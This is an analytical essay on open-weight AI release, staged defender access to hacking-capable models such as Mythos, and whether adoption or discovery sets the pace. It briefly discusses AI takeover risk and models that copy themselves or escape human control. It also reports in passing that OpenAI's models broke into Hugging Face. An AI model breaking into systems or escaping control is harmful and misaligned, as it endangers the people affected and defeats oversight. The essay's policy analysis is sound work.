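Lambert told Turing Post that he didn't believe open models would ever catch up with closed ones, but he valued them for research, as an engine for exploration. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI called the gap between how most people use AI and what AI can do "immense". It wanted models about as capable as those of the time, including open-source ones, to spread with little extra regulation. It also called for a field of AI resilience comparable to cybersecurity, but did not claim that open models would create one.

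Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who doesn't campaign for open release, wrote in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025) that open weights reduce the risk of an AI takeover by helping safety researchers outside the companies and by raising society's awareness of AI's capabilities and dangers. He left the second claim largely undefended because it depends on hard estimates of the value of broader awareness. He also said the benefits would be substantially lower if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models. Such access would replace much of the research benefit, but not necessarily the effect on public awareness.

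One reader replied that safety researchers had barely used the full weights of DeepSeek's large models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If that is right, companies could provide most of the research benefit by publishing small models, which become dangerously capable later than large ones. Greenblatt agreed that the value of releasing more large models was uncertain.

Bernardi and colleagues have the most developed account of preparation. They argue that a society that prepares well can tolerate more open models, but they do not claim that open models make a society better at preparing. They define societal adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability once it has spread to a given extent. For example, if a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into revealing passwords, the company can make its staff's contact details harder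 to obtain (avoidance), train people to recognise such emails (defence) and place misleading documents on its servers to limit the value of whatever the criminal steals (remedy).

The paper says that early information gives people more time to adapt. That information can come from reports on large training runs, tests before release, usage statistics or incident records, none of which require publishing weights. The paper recommends staged release for companies with frontier systems. Advocates of open weights can cite it to show why early exposure matters, but it gives no reason to prefer downloadable models.

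### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, explained why the timing of open release matters. She wrote that training the best model becomes more expensive each year, while matching any fixed level of ability becomes much cheaper. A government can therefore watch the frontier by following a few companies with enormous computing clusters, but to keep a particular ability away from terrorists it has to watch more and more people, because within a couple of years a model with that ability may run on a good gaming computer.

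OpenAI estimated in November 2025 that the cost of a given level of AI ability had been falling about 40-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost $25 in a year and about 63 cents in two.

The adaptation buffer is the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its becoming cheap and widely available. At first, only a few companies have the capability, and tests of their models show what attackers will soon be able to do. Other developers then learn to reproduce it at lower cost. The buffer ends when one of them releases a comparable open model, or when the capability becomes cheap and available in some other way. During the buffer, Toner wants governments to help operators of power grids and similar systems improve their security, get the best models built into defensive software, and plan for recovery from large attacks. Against biological threats,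 she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. She offers all of these proposals as sketches by a non-expert.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, in February 2026. GLM-5.2, which anyone could download, followed in June. In AISI's tests on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty. For these skills, the buffer between the closed model's release and that of a comparable open model was four months.

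AISI also tested the models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, which put it just under seven months behind on longer attacks. AISI treats this second comparison as weaker evidence because it had fewer such simulations and the simulated networks had no active defenders. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a later analysis by Barry at Epoch AI, put GLM-5.3 about as far behind the closed frontier.

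Toner described two ways to lengthen the buffer. Governments and companies can delay the spread of a capability, or researchers can forecast it clearly enough for preparations to begin before it exists. She thought a clear enough forecast already existed for AI that helps novices create known pathogens, partly because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to being able to do this.

Her argument supports open models only when they arrive after a delay, since their release is one of the things that ends the buffer. She values the current practice of keeping frontier models private for months or years before open equivalents appear. Lambert, who is much keener on open models, called a delay of 6 to 18 months a "total blessing". Scott Alexander, who is neutral about them, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that if closed AI were under control and open AI dangerous,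 a lead of about six months would give the closed systems time to warn people and prepare. Regular open releases could still help by giving defenders a deadline. An operator who expects a free equivalent of today's best hacking model within six months has a stronger reason to act than one who hopes the model will stay private.

Toner also criticises open-source advocates for stopping too soon. They show that permanent restriction would be oppressive and wouldn't work, then conclude that governments shouldn't try it, but this does nothing about the attacks. The buffer might be too short for the work defenders need to do. Someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. She doesn't expect the strategy to help much against AI systems that escape human control.

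### The reply to the charge of irreversibility

The developer of an open model cannot withdraw it and, as AISI points out, also cannot monitor its use, ban a user or improve the safeguards on existing copies. Advocates concede this in the industry letter, which says that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. They still oppose prohibition because, they argue, attackers will use advanced AI anyway and defenders need something comparable.

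A second reply is that closed models are less reversible than they look. The letter notes that intruders can breach them. A company that keeps its weights can switch off its own model but can't prevent a rival from publishing an equivalent a few months later. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's LLaMA leaked a week after the company offered it to researchers on request. These examples show that withholding a model may fail, which is a reason to prepare for that outcome but not evidence that a company loses nothing by making the release certain.

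Kapoor and colleagues offer a more precise reply. They argue that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, the danger they add beyond that of closed models and existing tools such as web search. If a model repeats what a criminal can find in an encyclopedia, being unable to recall it does little harm. In early 2024 they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws but considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, where open models had already done clear harm and could run on a phone.

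The low estimate for software flaws assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. By April 2026, Lambert considered the threat to computer systems far more tangible than the fears about earlier models, and he accepted that it might become a reason not to publish text models above a certain level of ability.

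The paper also says that its framework doesn't account for dangers nobody yet understands. This is a problem for the argument that outsiders will discover hidden abilities, because the more there is for them to find, the less the developer knew when it released the weights, which it can't undo. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes to reduce the problem by judging each model on its demonstrated safety and the context, sharing more capable models under the right conditions and withholding them when there is a credible threat of misuse. Testers could use the adaptation buffer to inform these decisions, though they would still miss some abilities.

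Greenblatt openly accepts that open weights could cause many deaths. He estimated that open models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would cause about 100,000 expected deaths a year, mostly by slightly raising the chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. He called this total quite uncertain. He put the added chance at somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points a year and COVID's toll at around 30 million. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths, so his total implies a larger increase or deadlier pandemics.

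He still thought release at that level would probably do more good than harm, because he put the chance of AI takeover at roughly 30 percent and believed outside research and public awareness would reduce it. He would change his mind about models that could make AI research progress perhaps one and a half times as fast, or that could copy themselves and survive without human help.

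## The case for holding a capability back until defenders are ready

Some writers would withhold models earlier than Greenblatt would, starting when the models become very good at breaking into computers, and would restrict hosted models as well as open weights. They argue for staged access, in which such a model goes first to the people who can repair the software it could attack, or to a government, and to the public later or never.

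Attackers and defenders gain from the same model because both start by looking for flaws in software, but defenders have more work to do after finding one. An attacker needs an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. The software's maker has to write a patch, test it, release it and wait for users to install it. Skipping the tests is dangerous. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026, *Beyond Glasswing*).

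Organisations can be very slow to install patches. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, cites a survey in which only 15 percent of organisations running industrial control systems installed patches monthly or more often. Hospitals and utilities have trouble taking systems offline, and some old equipment no longer gets patches at all.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical game to work out what this difference implies. Each week the attacker and the defender each attempt one step, and a better model raises the chance that the step succeeds. When both sides moved from GPT-4o to Anthropic's much stronger Mythos, attacks became more frequent but the defender's losses hardly changed. When only the defender had Mythos and the attacker had the previous model, the defender's losses fell from 13.2 to 9.5, where a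 week's attack on an unpatched flaw counts as a loss of 1.

Five copies of GPT-5.1, each playing a different security expert, estimated the chances of success in this game. The direction of the result is more believable than its size, and it depends on the assumption that defenders have more steps to complete.

Defenders need to prepare quickly because other companies could build similar models. If they couldn't, the developer could lock its model away and defenders could take their time. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards. If that is right, locking Mythos away would only postpone the attacks, and defenders should use it in the meantime.

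### The model of coordinated vulnerability disclosure

Security researchers have faced a smaller version of this problem for three decades. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes the details later. Google Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in widely used software, gives the maker 90 days. If the maker releases a patch in that time, users get another 30 days to install it. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets 7 days instead of 90.

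The deadline puts pressure on companies to fix flaws quickly. The team adopted it because patches were taking too long to be released. By July 2019, companies had fixed 96.9 percent of the flaws the team reported within the deadline or a short grace period, according to Google Project Zero (2019).

Landolt and colleagues say that keeping a software flaw secret until it is patched works under three conditions. Attackers must not already know of the flaw, the software's maker must patch it before others rediscover it, and users must install the patch before attackers can work out an exploit from it. AI weakens all three, because many people can now search for the same flaws cheaply and models can turn a patch into an exploit within hours. Landolt and colleagues therefore want to restore the defenders' advantage at an earlier stage, by controlling who gets the model.

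The analogy fits the individual flaws that a model finds, because fixing them during a temporary head start can provide lasting protection. Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. The maintainers have patched it, so a criminal who gets an equally good model next year can't use that flaw against an updated machine.

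The comparison with privately reporting a software flaw fails for the model's general ability, which nobody can patch. A better model will find flaws that Mythos missed, and programmers will keep writing new code with new flaws. Far more people also need warning. A researcher who finds one flaw usually has to tell only one software maker, but Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need access to the most advanced tools. The AI company also chooses when the head start ends and can extend it, because no outside researcher holds it to a deadline.

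*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) warns AI researchers against borrowing conclusions from computer security. It argues that disclosing software flaws often favours defence, but that this depends on whether adequate defensive measures exist and whether others would have discovered the flaws anyway. The warning matters most for capabilities outside computing. If a model helped people make pathogens, defenders would have no equivalent of a software patch to send to everyone within weeks.

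Since July 2025, Project Zero has announced within about a week which product has a flaw and when the deadline expires, while keeping the technical details private (Willis, 2025). An AI company can easily do something similar by announcing what a model can do long before releasing it. This would narrow the awareness gap without giving attackers the model, so it is compatible with much of Christiano's case for openness.

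### How long a head start has to be

Suppose a company gives a model to defenders on 1 January and plans to release it to everyone *h* months later. Attackers will get a comparable model from somewhere else *c* months after 1 January. The important repairs take *r* months. Defenders finish in time only if *r* is less than both *h* and *c*.

Suppose the repairs take five months and the company holds the capability back for six. If attackers can't get it elsewhere, defenders finish a month before the release. If someone publishes an equally capable open-weight model after three months, attackers have the capability for two months before the repairs are finished, even if the company keeps waiting.

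If a model is held back for six months and rivals then take three months to build an unguarded copy, defenders have nine months before attackers can use the capability. This assumes that rivals can't start copying the model until its public release and that the public version's safeguards stop attackers from misusing it. If the safeguards fail on the first day, defenders have only six months.

In reality nobody knows these times in advance. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, treats them as random and derives the chance that a defender finishes before both the attackers' substitute and the public release:

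P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, λ is the rate at which attackers obtain a substitute, and τ is the length of the head start in years. If defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5) and attackers need three months (λ = 4), a one-year head start succeeds 11 percent of the time. Even an endless head start would do no better, because attackers usually obtain a substitute before defenders are protected. With Commey's baseline averages of about five months for defenders and just over a year for attackers, a one-year head start succeeds 70 percent of the time. These times are illustrative, but the formula shows why faster repair can help more than a longer wait.

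Holding Mythos back would probably give some defenders enough time to patch, but not all. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (May 2026) put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. Landolt and colleagues allow another nine weeks for the patch to reach all users, based on average repair times in the software industry, for a total of eleven weeks. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, by Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, cites estimates that Chinese models are three to seven months behind American ones. An average repair would just fit within the three-month estimate, but a factory that installs patches twice a year would miss it.

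American rivals were faster. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt say that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos on cybersecurity benchmarks within weeks, although Mythos scored 57.2 and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 on a US government test of writing exploits. But GPT-5.5 had safeguards against being used to write exploits. For defenders, *c* ends when attackers can use a comparable model, which may be well after a rival has built one.

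The eleven weeks also exclude the time findings wait for someone to confirm they are real and write a report, which must happen before a maintainer can start on a patch. By late May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75, and some maintainers asked it to slow down. In September, Garrity (2026) calculated in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that fewer than 10 percent of 26,153 findings of all severities had reached a maintainer after almost five months, so repair had not begun on the rest.

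Landolt and colleagues calculated an ideal head start of about 168 days for Mythos. That figure depends on the penalty they assigned to delay, and it assumes that the attacker stays one model behind until the public release. If a comparable open model arrived after four months, as one did for Claude Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, roughly the last seven weeks of the head start would be wasted.

The best evidence on whether a head start works comes from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), which compared American companies that had Mythos with Chinese technology companies that couldn't get it. The companies with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to the others, and took no longer to fix reported flaws. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4 percent.

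The share of disclosed flaws that were exploited fell because the companies disclosed so many more, while the number exploited did not change relative to other large companies outside China. The result eases the fear that many more disclosures would lead to many more attacks, at least in the first months. It doesn't show that attacks became rarer, and Mosk could not observe whether users installed the patches.

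### Who wants staged access, and for what

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, would use Mythos to repair their own and open-source software. Anthropic reasoned that such abilities would soon spread, possibly to people not committed to using them safely. In May, it added that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a public version. Simon Willison, who was not a partner, called extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off".

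In *Asymmetry by Design*, Ee, Covino and colleagues (2025) had already proposed "differential access", which means shaping who can use AI hacking tools so that defenders gain more than attackers. A year later, Ee and Kraprayoon thought the companies had kept the model from attackers but had no plan for helping defenders such as water utilities use it. They want a government programme to choose the most exposed defenders, adapt the models into tools for them, and send engineers to install those tools. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want the US government to negotiate access for federal agencies and infrastructure operators. They also want defenders to have cheaper models, since Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller ones.

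The software industry group BSA (2026) recommended a voluntary process in which trusted defenders get new models first. An executive order of 2 June asked US officials to design a voluntary framework that could give the government access before those defenders. Developers may give the government a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). Thirty days may be enough to test a model and choose partners, but most repairs would have to wait until the partners get their own early access.

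In its April action plan, OpenAI rejected both unrestricted release and confining these abilities to a few organisations. It released GPT-5.5 to all customers with safeguards, and relaxed some of the restrictions for security workers who proved their identity.

In September, after OpenAI's own models had broken into Hugging Face, Sam Altman gave a different reason for delay. He expected OpenAI to be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety", and Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* took him to mean that companies will have to slow releases while they improve their controls. Anthropic was waiting partly for other people to fix their software, whereas Altman was talking about developers learning to control their models. Patches don't give developers that control, so a company could have good reason to wait even after everyone else had patched their software.

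### A larger jump at the end

Holding a model back widens the gap between internal and public capabilities, and the AI Futures Project objects that society may be less prepared when the gap finally closes. Ee and Kraprayoon, who support staged access, recognise this danger and compare it to China's zero-Covid policy, which kept the virus out for two years while many elderly people remained unvaccinated. When the policy ended, a wave of deaths followed.

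Supporters of delay say the waiting period has to include an active effort to prepare defenders. A developer can also widen access in steps rather than all at once. Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access in June, and in August it described a further step in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Customers could have Mythos scan their own code and receive a list of flaws with suggested patches, but they could not ask the model for an exploit.

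This is a good reply for computer security, where customers can benefit from a patch without understanding the model that wrote it. It is much weaker for the wider public. A school that receives safer software doesn't learn how the next model will affect its exams, and would still encounter the model's other abilities all at once.

### Power for the chosen few

Whoever chooses the first users gives them an advantage over everyone else. R Street Institute's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* criticises Anthropic's programme for heavily favouring large, well-known companies. IAPS noted that the first partners did not appear to include the main manufacturers of industrial control equipment, such as Siemens and Rockwell. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) raises the same concern about countries, whose defenders may lose access because of the price or another government's export decision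 while their enemies keep using frontier models to attack.

In Commey's model, restricting a capability can delay defenders more than skilled attackers. A spy agency can steal an AI model, distil it or buy access through a middleman, but a small hospital usually can't. Restriction may still be worthwhile, because it also delays the many less skilled attackers who would use a public model. When Commey ran the model with 2,048 combinations of assumptions, a head start for defenders followed by public release was best in 31 percent of them and permanent restriction in 18 percent. Immediate release of open weights, with or without safeguards, was best in the rest. These shares changed a great deal with the range of assumptions, so they don't settle which policy is right.

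The usual reply is that the chosen companies make software that everyone uses, so their repairs protect people who never had the model. Mosk found that the programme also had an unplanned benefit, because independent researchers shifted their effort towards software that Mythos had not reached. After the programme began, those who had searched only the chosen companies' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code.

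Neither effect removes the inequality. Mosk still found a growing difference in software security between American and Chinese firms, and people who depend on the excluded firms' products share the disadvantage. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run such work. The developer would then no longer choose among defenders when some of them are its customers, although it could still withdraw the model.

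### Claims that outsiders cannot check

A company that withholds a model asks the public to believe the model is too dangerous to release, and that claim is also flattering publicity. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called Project Glasswing a "fantastic PR move", said Mythos was no better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic withheld the details and said "trust us". Garrity's later check found some reason for suspicion. Among published findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as serious, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent as serious. Anthropic's totals of repaired flaws were also inconsistent.

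Some secrecy is unavoidable while flaws remain unpatched, but a company can still make its findings checkable later. Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of many findings, which are short codes computed from a text. A hash doesn't reveal the text, but anyone who later sees the text can confirm that it matches. A match can show that Anthropic had written up a flaw by a certain date, but not that the flaw was serious or that another model would have missed it.

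Outside testers can answer the second question if they get access. Mythos was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. This counts against the claim that Mythos was nothing special, though the test measured attacking more than searching for flaws. Public records of disclosed flaws can also be checked without Anthropic's permission, and Mosk used them to confirm that Anthropic's partners were disclosing far more. But these records appear only months later, when much of the head start is gone.

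## The case that adoption, not discovery, sets the pace

The arguments for early release, open weights and staged access all assume that how soon people learn of an AI capability matters a great deal. Research on how technologies spread gives some reason to doubt this. It suggests that a new capability affects most people only years later, after they and their employers have changed how they work, so a surprising announcement does little damage by itself. Research on how governments choose their priorities raises a different doubt, because officials often ignore a problem until a shock makes them look at it. If that is right, officials who learn of AI advances gradually might see no reason to prepare for them.

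### From invention to adaptation

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI adoption will be slow in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" to reject the idea that it is something like a separate species that may become superintelligent. The word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

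*AI as Normal Technology* divides the path from a capability to its effects into invention, innovation and diffusion. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and the products spread through society. Diffusion has two parts, because individuals can start using a tool long before organisations and laws adapt to it. The table follows Narayanan's slides of the same name.

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it |
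|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps its users | Products are less reliable than test scores suggest |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users need time to learn, and some uses are unsafe |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

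A better model doesn't automatically make a better product. AI can pass the bar exam, but, as Narayanan points out, lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. Developers need to see a product in use to find out where it fails, so slow adoption also slows innovation. Narayanan cites this as one reason self-driving cars took decades.

Adaptation usually takes longest. In an interview with O'Reilly, Narayanan gave the example of factories powered by one big central steam plant. Their owners gained little at first from switching to electricity. The large gains came after they reorganised the factories around electric motors.

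The slides cite an estimate that 40 percent of US adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. This would raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, assuming that AI makes an assisted hour about 25 percent more productive. The gain is small because people used AI for so few hours. These figures are from 2025 or earlier, and many more people use AI now.

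How widely doctors have adopted AI depends on the kind of use. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) discusses a survey in which most American doctors said they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024.

### Why a slow change can feel sudden

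In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that no capability threshold will bring a sudden economic shock. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was impossible to miss and had immediate effects. A company that announced AGI would still have to wait for other people to build products, train workers and change laws. If an industry needs ten years to reorganise around a technology, hearing about it six months earlier gives the industry only 5 percent more time.

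That reasoning applies better to industries that adopt AI than to the companies that develop it. A developer's own researchers can use a new model as soon as it finishes training, without waiting for a regulator or a customer. The AI Futures Project worries about this use, in which each model helps build the next. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI research has its own bottlenecks, such as computing costs and the need to gather real-world data. But they accept that they could be wrong about self-improvement, and that it might cause some sudden effects even if most adoption stayed slow.

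They also changed their minds about why AI feels so sudden. At first they attributed this to a bias that makes any current change seem bigger than past ones. They now think AI really does arrive differently. People who got the internet at home in the 1990s had often waited years for computers to become affordable, and had practised at work or at a friend's house. A new chatbot feature reaches hundreds of millions of people at once, and each has to decide whether to use it.

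Narayanan and Kapoor argue that giving people access to a feature is deployment, not diffusion, because having access is different from using it well. Their argument still partly supports the claim that sudden knowledge overwhelms institutions. A head teacher who must decide this term how to handle a tool that pupils already have is short of time, even if the school takes years to change how it teaches.

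Adoption can also speed up when a company redesigns its product. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the very low early use of reasoning models in ChatGPT as evidence of slow diffusion. Use rose sharply once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so at least part of the obstacle had been that users had to pick the model from a menu. That kind of delay is much easier to remove than the one in the steam-powered factories.

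### Attackers don't have to reorganise

In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson tested the theory against recent events in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Thompson agreed with them about jobs. US growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment was rising even in occupations that had seemed vulnerable to AI. But he thought AI was quickly becoming dangerous in areas such as hacking and biology, with abilities that even its developers hadn't foreseen, and that this justified extraordinary government action.

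Kapoor and Narayanan answered that they had never relied on slow adoption to protect people from misuse. An attacker can do harm without the slow work of changing an organisation. Their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability, and on how well society can withstand attacks. They called Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme to give defenders early use of Mythos, important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies would remain poorly defended.

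This large exception reverses the usual implication of slow adoption. If hospitals take years to adopt better defences while criminals adopt a better model in days, slow adoption increases the damage from a sudden advance. Narayanan also warns in his slides that trying to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading makes shocks "much more sudden when they do occur". On misuse, then, he agrees with people who want earlier exposure that a long delay can end in a bigger jump.

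*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but argues that AI might still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, put more weight on AI self-improvement and was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor had barely discussed it. They replied that better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the technology, and that researchers were nowhere close to self-improving AI.

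By 2026 they were treating that possibility more seriously. In July, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework in *What will be left for us to work on?* as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as self-improvement. He still denied that anything a company achieved in the lab would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November he and Kapoor launched a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani. Its announcement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), lists the prospects of self-improvement as a subject that needs better evidence, and repeats that human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than AI capability will.

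The July qualification is reasonable, but it leaves out the case that most worries the AI Futures Project. The framework is therefore much better evidence of how offices and factories will respond to an advance than of what might happen inside an AI company.

### OpenAI's measure of the use gap

OpenAI agrees that adoption lags but draws a more commercial conclusion. *Ending the Capability Overhang* (OpenAI, 2026), published in January, uses "capability overhang" to mean the gap between what AI tools can do and how ordinary customers use them. This is the use gap, possibly mixed with the awareness gap, since some people may not know about the better tools.

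OpenAI measured how much reasoning its models did for each user by counting the tokens, or small pieces of text, in the reasoning steps a model writes before answering. It called the total "thinking capabilities". To compare people with the same access, it looked only at subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month.

A subscriber at the 95th percentile used seven times as much reasoning as the median subscriber. Per message, the difference was almost threefold. If the same people were at the top of both rankings, they must also have sent somewhat more than twice as many messages. Part of the sevenfold difference therefore reflects how often people use ChatGPT rather than how hard their questions are. OpenAI's employees used 15 times as much reasoning as the typical Plus subscriber.

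OpenAI then compared more than 70 countries with many ChatGPT users, and found that the leading ones used three times as much reasoning per active Plus subscriber as the lagging ones. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest averages. OpenAI acknowledges that the $20 subscription takes a larger share of income in poorer countries, so subscribers there may be unusually heavy users. Because the averages cover only Plus subscribers, not whole populations, a country with a few thousand enthusiastic programmers could rank above one where millions of people use ChatGPT for ordinary office work.

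Reasoning tokens measure how much reasoning a model does, not how much the user benefits. A student who gives ChatGPT an enormous puzzle for fun uses many tokens. Fleurique Franke, a Dutch doctor whom OpenAI presents as an example of success, probably uses few when she has ChatGPT draft replies to patients from national guidelines, but she estimates that this saves her a third of her time. A more efficient model might also solve the same problem with fewer tokens, so measured use would fall even though the user had lost nothing.

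The ratio also doesn't show how much ability people are wasting, because the heaviest users of almost any product use it several times as much as the typical customer, and many customers have no need for more. OpenAI calls its measure an imperfect proxy because it doesn't capture the limit of what the tools can do. The company believes the figures understate the overhang, since they leave out subscribers to its more expensive plan and programmers who access the models in other ways.

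Among active users of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, 19 percent had never used data analysis and 14 percent had never used reasoning, even though their employers had already paid for both. More access would not help these people, though training might.

The evidence of benefit comes from a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, in which those who used more of the advanced features reported saving more time. But keen users may overestimate their savings, and people whose jobs suit AI will both use it more and gain more from it. George Osborne, the former British chancellor who runs the company's programme for governments, went beyond what the survey could show when he wrote in *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) that differences in use "already translate into real productivity gains".

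Osborne's post also announced an expansion of that programme, OpenAI for Countries, which offers governments training, products for schools and help with cybersecurity. OpenAI sells AI, so it has an obvious reason to describe low use as a problem and its own services as the solution. That doesn't make its usage data false, but it is a reason to give the data more weight than OpenAI's views on how people should use AI.

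Its account of Estonia does suggest that institutions can sometimes move quickly. By January 2026, every secondary school there had ChatGPT Edu, and more than 60 percent of teachers used it weekly for planning lessons, grading and similar work. Teachers can change how they do those tasks on their own, but redesigning the curriculum or the national exams would take much longer.

### Shocks as a spur to action

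Political scientists have studied for decades why governments suddenly act on problems they have long neglected. John Kingdon's book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three usually separate streams: problems people want solved, proposals specialists have been developing, and political conditions, such as an election result or the public mood. A policy window opens when events bring the streams together, and advocates with a proposal ready can attach it to the problem everyone is discussing. The window may close within months as attention moves elsewhere.

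A disaster can open such a window. Thomas Birkland, who developed the study of these "focusing events", defined them as sudden, relatively rare events that cause harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and that officials and the public learn of at about the same time. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 helped to end years of deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. But an event also needs advocates if it is to change policy. An organised community of scientists and engineers pressed for safer buildings to withstand earthquakes, while hurricanes had no comparable group and led mostly to arguments about relief.

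This research challenges the argument for gradual exposure. If each model is only slightly better than the last, officials may never find a good moment to act. A surprise leaves them less time to respond but gives them a reason to act.

AI policy has followed the pattern in several cases. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) attributes policy shifts to high-profile incidents involving discrimination, surveillance and a lack of transparency. Its examples include opposition to an algorithm Britain used to select visa applicants, and a California law that requires bots to identify themselves. These incidents mostly involved harm from systems already in use. A discovery shock can happen before anyone has been hurt, so it resembles Birkland's events only in revealing what might go wrong later.

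Jason Yung applies the idea of policy windows to international cooperation, which he thinks often becomes possible only after a crisis or a dramatic change in perception. The announcement of his talk, *AI Policy Tuesday*, credits ChatGPT with making it possible to discuss existential risk at Britain's AI summit in 2023. By the Paris summit in 2025, participants were dismissing the same concerns as "science fiction". This change is consistent with a closing policy window, but two summits with different hosts are weak evidence.

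Attention to AI safety also returns after it fades. In September 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face and an Anthropic researcher had publicly resigned, safety again dominated the debate about AI. According to Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, this has happened at least once a year since an open letter called for a pause in 2023. Governments have therefore had several chances to act, and people who missed one could prepare for the next.

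Institutions sometimes act before a shock. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) describes how SymPy, a free mathematics program maintained largely by volunteers, dealt with code written by AI. In October 2025 a contributor started a discussion about the growing number of poor AI-generated submissions. Another contributor drafted a policy in January, and the project adopted it. In February an autonomous AI agent submitted code, and the maintainers realised that their rules covered only people who used AI. They proposed a revision the next day, and the resulting policy bans autonomous agents.

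SymPy's members acted before the incident because they could see a problem growing. The incident then revealed what they had missed, and they could fix it quickly because they already had a policy to amend. A small project can change its rules far more easily than a government can, but the case shows that a sudden incident can add to what people learn from gradual exposure.

### What governments do in a hurry

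A shock can make officials act, but not necessarily well. Kapoor and Narayanan, in their reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, recall that after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill to restrict bomb-making instructions. The first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any such information on the internet. The version that eventually passed applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. Legislators took up the subject because of the bombing, but they removed the worst part of the bill during the slower process of passing it.

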